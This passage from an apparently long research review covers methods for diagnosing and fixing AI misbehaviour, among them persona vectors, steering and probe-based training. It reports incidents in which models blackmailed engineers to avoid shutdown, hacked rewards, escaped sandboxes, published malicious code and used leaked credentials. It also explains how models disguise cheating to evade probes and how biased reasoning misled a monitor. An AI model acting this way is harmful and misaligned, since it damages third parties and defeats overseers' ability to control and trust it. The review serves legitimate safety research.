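2. 10,000 good examples spread as widely as possible over chat, programming and agentic tasks.
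3. 5,000 good examples chosen with the help of the diagnosis.
4. 5,000 good examples chosen with the help of a false diagnosis, based on randomly selected features.

The false diagnosis is a control. If it works as well as the real one, the benefit didn't come from knowing the cause. People who haven't seen the diagnosis should write the final tests, so that the tests don't favour the contexts it identified. The researchers should then train a new model in the same flawed environment and reuse each set of examples on it, since a fix that works on one model may not work on another.

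If the broad data did as well as the diagnosed data on all of these tests, the developer would have little reason to pay to diagnose that kind of failure. Reward hacking would be a good first case to test, because so much of the misbehaviour remained after chat-style retraining. The budget should also include the researchers' time, which could easily cost more than the computing.

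## Fixes built on a diagnosis and whether they reach the next model

A diagnosis can help fix the model that misbehaved without improving its successor. If a developer ablates a flattery direction in one model and then trains the next from new weights, the next model won't have the ablation. It also won't have it if the developer reuses the old model's pretrained weights, because they date from before the change. Data, rewards, environments and tests are separate from the model, so fixes to them can carry over to the next one.

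| What the developer changes | What reaches a next model trained afresh |
|---|---|
| Activations, by steering or ablation | Nothing, unless researchers find the direction again |
| Weights | Nothing, unless the next model starts from the changed weights |
| Training data, rewards or environments | The repair, if the developer reuses them |
| The training method | The procedure, though researchers must rebuild any vectors it needs |
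| Tests | A way to notice the fault, but not a cure |

A model's weights can also influence the next model indirectly, because developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Claude Opus 4 draft examples of ethical advice, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. Mostly, though, researchers who want to improve the next model have to turn what they find inside the old one into better data, rewards, environments, training methods or tests.

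### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers need only a written description of a trait to extract its vector automatically, and they choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Each vector is specific to one model, but researchers can reuse the description to extract a new vector from the next model.

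One use is to screen training data. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The answer in the training data has a projection of 6 onto the flattery vector, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has a projection of 2. Training on this example would push the model about 4 units towards flattery. If both answers had a projection of 6, the example would hardly push the model, despite the high reading. A developer can remove the examples with the largest gaps, and the cleaned dataset will then work for any later model, with or without the vector. The model loses whatever capabilities the discarded examples would have taught. However, screening finds only traits that someone thought to describe, and it can't repair a flawed reward.

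In the other use, preventative steering, researchers add the vector for the bad trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. In the same example, ordinary training would change the weights to supply the missing 4 units. If steering already supplies them, training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction, and the projection falls back to about 2 when the steering stops. If steering supplies only 3 units, training may still change the weights to supply the last one.

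Its developers recommend the method because it preserves scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked this and also measured how often the models gave in to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%, and repeated the training with increasing amounts of steering. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as steering increased. The other results, at the strongest steering, were less reassuring:

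| Model | Trait | Trait expression | Successful attacks, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Preventative steering kept the models capable but left much of the trait in place. The hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. This side effect made the models safer, perhaps because it undid damage from the hallucination data. But steering against sycophancy made the larger Qwen model less safe on a second benchmark, raising its compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

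### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. The forward pass works like the ablation of refusal described earlier, which turned the activation (5, 2, 5) into (0.8, 2, −0.6). The method also removes the concept from the gradient in the backward pass. In the earlier attribution example, the gradient's product with the refusal direction was −0.1, so the adjusted gradient is

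(−0.1, 0.3, −0.05) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−0.04, 0.3, 0.03),

and its product with the refusal direction is zero. Training gets no signal through this layer to make the model refuse more or less, but it can still teach chemistry along the second entry.

Removing a concept during fine-tuning is risky because the model may need that concept to learn its task. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the model stayed aligned but failed to learn the training data. That failure did no harm because the data was bad advice, but real training data usually contains something worth learning.

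In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) built nine tests around this problem. In each, the training data combined a trait the model should learn with one it shouldn't. For example, one dataset gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was to teach the model French without causing emergent misalignment. On average, preventative steering was among the best of the established methods at keeping the good trait while suppressing the bad one, and concept ablation fine-tuning was not. Results varied widely between tests, so a developer couldn't safely choose a method from the averages alone.

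### Prevention without looking inside

Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind preventative steering through prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass. A model that cheats in training is then following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to cheat when nobody asks. The developer removes the instruction before deployment.

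Riché and colleagues report that the reward hacking study by MacDiarmid's team found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The models still learned to hack, but the hacking led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. An inoculation prompt is a line of text in the training environment, so developers can reuse it for the next model with almost no extra work.

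The prompt can also become a trigger for misbehavior. Riché's team found that models inoculated with a prompt about an evil assistant could misbehave when told they were *not* evil, or when a harmless prompt used some of the same words. Dubiński and colleagues had reported similar triggers. Inoculation can suppress the good trait as well, and it works poorly when no prompt can elicit the bad one.

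Preventative steering did better than inoculation prompting in such cases. Riché's team set up three, including one in which models trained on French answers written in a cipher they couldn't yet use. Preventative steering succeeded in two, while inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. This is some evidence that access to internals helps. But the team's own method, the inoculation adapter, did well in all three without any analysis of internals. Researchers train a small add-on to show the bad trait, attach it and keep it frozen during the main training, and then discard it. An adapter with random weights had no such effect, so it matters that the adapter has learned the trait.

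These adapters worked about as well when their training examples came from an unrelated source. A developer could therefore keep one set of bad examples and train a new adapter on it for each model generation. The basic version produced far fewer surprising triggers than prompting. Its average advantage over the older methods is uncertain, and it retained less of the good trait than prompting or preventative steering.

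### The source of the blackmail

Preventing a trait from spreading is useful when the developer knows that the data is bad. In 2025 Anthropic had a failure whose source was unclear. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, Claude 4 among them, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov's team considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
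- The behaviour spread from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar agentic scenario the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

The team now thinks the third is largely responsible. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that safety training had shaped. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, alignment improved during reinforcement learning, which suggests that this stage was not the source of the misalignment.

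This argument infers a cause from the effects of changing the training, without examining the model's internals. It has gaps, since good stories can reduce blackmail even if bad stories didn't cause it, just as the assistant persona latent repaired models whose problem lay elsewhere. The reinforcement learning runs are also weak evidence about the capabilities training in the second explanation, because they used only environments aimed at harmlessness.

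The comparison of fixes is more convincing. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and averaged its misalignment over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime):

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
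| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data differs most from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. It still matched a dataset 28 times its size, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misalignment was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have).

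The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution mixed with fictional stories, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In the smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but it may not survive every kind of later training. In a comment on *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, a researcher reports that similar pretraining by their team did not reduce emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice.

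Researchers could have tested the preferred explanation more directly with internal analysis. If the model falls back on fictional AIs, features for such characters should be more active in the blackmail scenario than in an ordinary chat, and the assistant persona should be weaker. Changing the AI's name should shift both, and steering against the fictional characters should reduce blackmail. Researchers could run these checks on the finished model without training a new one. Kutasov's team describes a standard process of forming a hypothesis about the root cause and then testing it by training, for example with and without a suspect environment. Interpretability could help most at the first step, by ruling out hypotheses before anyone trains a model to test them.

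### A model trained to seek reward

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) studied what happens when nobody fixes those environments. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable.

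The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, did more than cheat on its tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint from which training started never made an unauthorised attack, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the hacks from that of so much reinforcement learning. Comparing Hacker-Opus with a copy trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments could separate the two effects.

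The practical lesson for the next model is to fix the environments, and the researchers reached it without finding a mediator. The model's written reasoning already showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, and Qi's team warns that ordinary alignment tests barely reveal the problem. The team calls for new auditing techniques, including some based on interpretability.

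On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is partly about the model's internals, so it makes sense to examine them. Researchers could compare Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint, find how its representation of graders changed, and check whether the change is visible in conversations where the model behaves well. This comparison would also be a much harder test for model diffing than the narrow fine-tunes used so far, because the training was broad and the researchers know where the fault came from.

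### Finding the place and fixing the fault

Even an accurate diagnosis may not show how to change a behaviour. The best-known evidence for this objection concerns facts. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence and then restore part of the model's original activations. GPT-J, a model from 2021, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and 0.001 when noise hides the name. If restoring a few layers brings the probability back to 0.5, those layers recover

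(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.54

of the effect, which suggests that they carry the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in this way, then tried to overwrite each with a false one, editing a single layer at a time. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%, so knowing where a fact seemed to be stored was almost no help in choosing where to edit it. Part of the reason may be that editing worked nearly everywhere, with an average score above 96% in every layer tested except the last, leaving little for tracing to explain.

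If an edit in almost any layer can override a fact, though, a successful edit doesn't show that the old fact is gone. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this by teaching three models the wrong sport for a set of athletes, editing either the components that tracing picked out or the layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after the edits based on tracing, compared with about 20% after the edits to the lookup layers. So localisation can help, if it finds the source of the information and not just a place that affects the output. Only this task showed a difference in relearning, however, because on a second set of facts the knowledge didn't return whichever layers they had edited.

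Researchers rarely know where a model stores something, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the locations themselves. They trained models on invented people's personal details, allowing each group of details to change only its own 5% of the maskable weights. They then used existing methods to erase some of the details and scored how well the changes singled out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method given the correct locations scored 0.915, and models edited with it leaked the fewest email addresses after further training designed to bring them back. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best existing method prevented leaks equally well.

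Precise localisation would therefore be useful, but current methods don't provide it, at least for facts. Tendencies such as flattery may be spread more widely within a model than facts are. Boglioni's team suggests confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training, which a developer could repeat in each new model.

The objection is weaker when the fix goes into the training data, because nobody has to choose a layer to edit. But the best place to correct a fault can still differ from where it originated. Kutasov's team traced blackmail mainly to pretraining, yet the most efficient fix they found was fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of advice.

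### Training against an internal signal

Even a good deception detector may stop being reliable if a developer penalises the next model whenever it fires. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) explains that a model can learn to evade a monitor used as a training target while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

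A simple reward shows how. Suppose a coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests, minus twice the score of a deception probe:

- An honest solution that passes, with a probe score of 0.1, gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A hard-coded solution, with a probe score of 0.9, gets 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.
- A hard-coded solution with an explanation that presents it as good engineering, with a probe score of 0.1, also gets 0.8.

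Training discourages plain cheating but doesn't favor honesty over disguised cheating. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, found such disguises in a realistic coding environment. As the 2026 review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes, they also found that honest solutions became much more likely when a strong probe penalty was combined with a strong penalty for straying from the original model's habits. For example, if both solutions would otherwise score 0.8, and the second penalty takes 0.5 from the cheat with its contorted explanation but only 0.1 from the honest solution, the honest solution scores higher, 0.7 to 0.3. In all four models they studied, sufficiently strong penalties produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

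Standard reinforcement learning doesn't send gradients through the probe, so it doesn't directly push the model to represent the same answer differently, but the activations can still drift. After ordinary training in an environment that rewarded hard-coding, with no probe penalty, general deception probes fell from near-perfect accuracy to around chance. A new probe trained on that kind of task still detected the cheating perfectly. Developers should expect to refit their probes after reinforcement learning, even if they never train against them.

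Goodfire has had some success using probes as rewards. Its method made a model 58% less likely to hallucinate, although that figure includes the effect of using the probes while the model was in use. The researchers calculated the reward by running the model's answers through a frozen copy of the original, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't distort the probes' readings. The probes still worked on the trained model afterwards. It probably helped that a model can easily be honest about facts by answering "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

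Preventative steering and concept ablation also use internals during training, but they don't reward the model for a clean reading. They can still fail if the model learns the behaviour by another route, as happened in *BLOCK-EM*, where misalignment returned with longer training. With either approach, the developer needs measures that played no part in training. These are especially important for a fix meant to last, because a penalty that trains one model to conceal the behaviour would do the same in every later generation that reuses it.

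### Evidence from successive models

No published study seems to have compared fixes made with and without an internal diagnosis across real model generations. Anthropic's releases come closest, but they compare two kinds of training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations very different from its training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic has used the broader methods, including the advice data and constitution documents, in every production model since Opus 4.5.

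This is good evidence that a data-based fix can last through several model generations, and that Anthropic could find one without locating a mediator. It is weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible, because the models also differed in size and much of their other training.

Lindsey's team used internal analysis to show that Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score was misleading, by steering the model against evaluation awareness. Training on thousands of scenarios built like the tests may have helped the model recognise them. If so, this narrow fix worked less well than the score suggested, which is useful to know before reusing the data.

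Researchers can run a direct comparison on a small model. Kutasov's team prepared four versions of a small Claude model with different data, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. Other researchers could add a fifth version, with data chosen from a diagnosis of the previous model's internals, and test all five on failures that neither group had seen.

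## A real investigation: the Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Most of the diagnoses described so far concerned faults that researchers had planted or could reproduce at will. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to diagnose failures it had neither planned nor predicted. In four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. The model then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

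### From a mistaken belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the test setup. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this account, the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The main evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation.

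The July account already contained a detail that didn't fit well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way out of this concern, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

On 9 September Anthropic revised its interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now blamed two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. The other is recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

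The two explanations call for different fixes. If the only problem was a false belief, the developer should seal the test environment and tell the model which systems are in scope. If the model also tends to explain away inconvenient evidence, those fixes wouldn't remove that tendency, and it could appear in the next model in a different setting.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly did this for only three outputs (1%). It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the issue for the other 27%.

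This comparison is slightly unfair to the original run, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question and the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its prompt should need more evidence. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is three times as likely if the system is real as if it is simulated. One output reduces those odds to 33 to 1. Five independent outputs shift them by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, making them 243 to 99 in favour of a real system. The prompt may excuse some early mistakes, but Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions after it first reached the internet.

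As evidence accumulated that its actions might affect real systems, the model became less likely to acknowledge this when asked. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might have such effects. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The rate was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped back to about 40% after a later compaction, which replaces the model's long history with a summary to save space. The model's view of its situation evidently depended a good deal on what happened to be in its context.

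Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13%). When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited its actions.

### Resampling edited transcripts

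Answers to questions can't show what caused an action, so the researchers also resampled edited transcripts. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. When the model continued for several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool outputs. A grader counted how often the harmful action recurred. The text before the cut is otherwise unchanged, so a difference in behaviour is an effect of the edit, which lets the researchers test what in the context triggered the action.

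The researchers resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had kept attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks, so this result is strong evidence against the July explanation.

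The belief did matter when the evidence was unambiguous. A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped every attempt to publish the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder about the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

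The other models responded to different edits:

| Model | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Almost no change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was real | Attempts by the original route fell to 0% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by asserting the environment was real | Stopping rose from 5.5% to 100% |
| Internal research model | Context altered to look fake | Stopping fell from 5.5% to 0% |
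| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a real business | Actions against the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Actions against the target fell from 69% to 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Actions against the target fell from 69% to 0% |

Opus 4.7 knew that it had found a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Training it to check its authorisation might have prevented the attack, but training it to recognise the real internet would not have. An early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, never called its environment simulated. It tried to abandon its broken task, but the command to quit didn't work. The four incidents look alike from outside, but a developer who assumed they had the same cause would probably have fixed only some of them.

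Resampling also gave Anthropic less reason for optimism. In July, the company had been encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had studied by then, recognised that a company was real and stopped by itself. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten turns were independent of the others, the model would stop within 200 turns about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰ = 0.68). If not, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

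These experiments are biased because each resampled run starts from a long history of bad behaviour, so the rates partly measure the model's tendency to continue that behaviour. The researchers also wrote the edits themselves, and an unconvincing edit could make a model look less responsive to evidence than it is.

### Two ways of reading the activations

Everything up to this point is behavioural evidence. Anthropic also used two interpretability tools to check whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state.

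One was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a written description and had already helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The description may reveal something in the activation that the model hasn't written down. In one passage, for example, Mythos 5 wrote about the "simulated internet", but according to the description of its activation, the network was real.

The researchers found 234 actions in which the model's text explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. They counted only cases in which the surrounding text didn't mention that possibility, because the NLA could otherwise have picked it up from that text.

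The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. Researchers collect many texts that contain a given word and average the model's activations just before the word appears. The average is a template for that word, and the lens measures how closely a new activation resembles it. Cosine similarity is one way to do this. Suppose the template for "perhaps" is (4, 0, 3) and the template for "definitely" is (0, 4, 3). The earlier example activation, (5, 2, 5), has a length of about 7.35, so its similarity to "perhaps" is

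(5 × 4 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 3) / (7.35 × 5) = 35 / 36.7 = 0.95.

Its similarity to "definitely" is 23 / 36.7 = 0.63. So the activation looks more like one that comes before "perhaps", even if the model then writes something else.

Templates for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored higher than usual at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences. The model wrote no such hedges in either set of sentences. The difference suggests unspoken doubt, but about 70% of the higher scores (8.2 / 11.6) would be expected without it.

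Anthropic calls this internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. NLAs can confabulate, and the T-lens scores one word at a time. The NLA figure also lacks a control like the one for the T-lens. Researchers could get one by running Mythos 5 in a simulated environment and counting how often the NLA descriptions call it real. If that also happened in 19% of cases, the 44 actions would not be evidence about the incident. A model may also need to represent the idea of something real in order to write "this isn't real".

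The NLA results for the follow-up answers are just as hard to interpret. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned rationalising, such as building a justification for continuing. These descriptions might reveal a hidden motive, or they might accurately summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue. The internal research model provides a better comparison, though one based on few examples. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on anyway, and the researchers found no reliable signal when it acknowledged the target was real and stopped.

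Anthropic says that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was misled by written reasoning in July, when it took the model's statements at face value, but in September it compared statements made under different conditions. It has more confidence in such comparisons than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually misjudge both conditions in the same way.

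The diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness would stand without either internal tool. The tools address the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 sincerely misjudged its situation or had doubts that it left out. The answer could affect whether the repair should train the model to weigh evidence better or to report its doubts. Neither tool can show that the doubts, if they existed, influenced what the model did. That would take an intervention, such as steering Mythos 5 towards a direction for "real" when it committed to its plan. Anthropic's list of methods doesn't include steering or ablation, so the investigation didn't identify a mediator in the sense used for the toxic persona latent.

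### The search for a training origin

Anthropic also looked for what in training had made the model reason this way, but found no definitive root cause. To measure the biased reasoning, researchers first wrote 12 simulated scenarios designed to elicit it and ran each one five times per model. A grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10.

They then used classifiers to search reinforcement learning transcripts for milder versions of the fault, in which a model noticed a rule and argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the classifiers flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. Across the examples collected, the most common form was reasoning that the tests wouldn't check whether the model had followed the rule (42% of flagged episodes). Because the rates didn't rise during training, Anthropic thinks its environments don't directly reward biased reasoning. This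 is reasonable evidence, but the rate could also stay fairly steady if some environments reward such reasoning and others discourage it. The rate also doesn't measure whether the remaining cases became more severe.

About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes resembled the incident more closely. In these, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Most came from a group of computer-use tasks with a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake, which may be part of the problem, because a model that spends most of its training in simulations could learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. However, late in training, Opus 5 showed this behaviour more often than Mythos 5 in the same kind of tasks (0.21% compared with 0.14%), and Opus 5 behaved much better in later tests, so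 the flawed tasks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The most useful lead was that Anthropic had left a few alignment environments out of the training of the released Mythos 5. These included tasks with a legitimate obstacle that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with the environments and one without. Weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now calls this a mistake based on imperfect information.

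For the September assessment, Anthropic compared the released model with a copy that had trained on more of these environments. Both started from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning:

| Version | Mean biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Common checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Trained further with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

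The score fell by 2.4 points with the additional environments and by 1.1 points in the released model. Because this result comes from changing the training, it is stronger evidence about the origin than anything in the incident transcripts. But the released version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the environments. A model that has learned to ask fewer questions might also be less likely to ask whether a target is in scope. To separate the two changes, Anthropic could train two more copies from the same checkpoint, one with both the extra environments and the new penalty and one with neither.

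The result also identifies a missing protection more than the source of the behavior. Leaving out the environments can count as a cause, but it doesn't explain why the model already scored 5.2 at the common checkpoint. Anthropic suspects that models differ in their attempts to leave a sandbox mainly because of reward hacking learned in flawed environments. Its reward-seeker study supports this explanation, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

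This search relied on training transcripts, saved checkpoints and the ability to train another copy of the model, which only the developer had. It did not use the model's activations.

### How the next models behaved

The assessment also covers two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each model through it 150 times. It counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. A separate test measured attempts to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming tasks.

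| Model | Severely harmful actions | Attempts to leave a sandbox | Mean biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1.6 |

The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but on severely harmful actions they are no better than Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 was more an exception than part of a steady decline in such actions. The biased-reasoning score doesn't explain why it did more harm, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse and did far less. Recklessness may account for the difference, or Mythos 5 may have been more capable of carrying out an attack.

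Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in these tests, which makes their behaviour harder to condemn, and Anthropic is cautious about what the rates of these actions imply for real systems.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed less biased reasoning, probably because of new reinforcement learning and alignment environments that Anthropic had introduced for other reasons. The diagnosis did not cause this improvement. Anthropic says that until it analysed the incidents, it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs. That the models improved without anyone targeting the fault supports the view that broad, good training is enough. Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with that view, because Anthropic had such training available and removed it when nothing in its tests showed how much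 the model needed it.

The diagnosis can still affect later models. Anthropic has added the simulated exercises to its pre-release tests and is expanding the alignment environments. It also learned that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of its monitors that reads transcripts afterward flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the written reasoning, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

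### A separate incident at the AI Security Institute

A second investigation covered a different set of runs. On 28 July, the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so the accidental connection in Anthropic's July explanation can't account for this case.

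In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported AISI's own diagnosis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the compaction summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model continue from there in a simulation or asked it about its situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK reduced this to 3 of 25.

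AISI also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as it had in Anthropic's incident. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic had called much the same fault biased reasoning.

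AISI had the models' full written reasoning but did not analyse their activations, so its agreement with Anthropic is good evidence that investigators can reach this diagnosis from behaviour alone. AISI could say less about how the behaviour arose in training. Its researchers suspect that training favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion helps finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect because they had no information about the training.

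### Why the newer models did better

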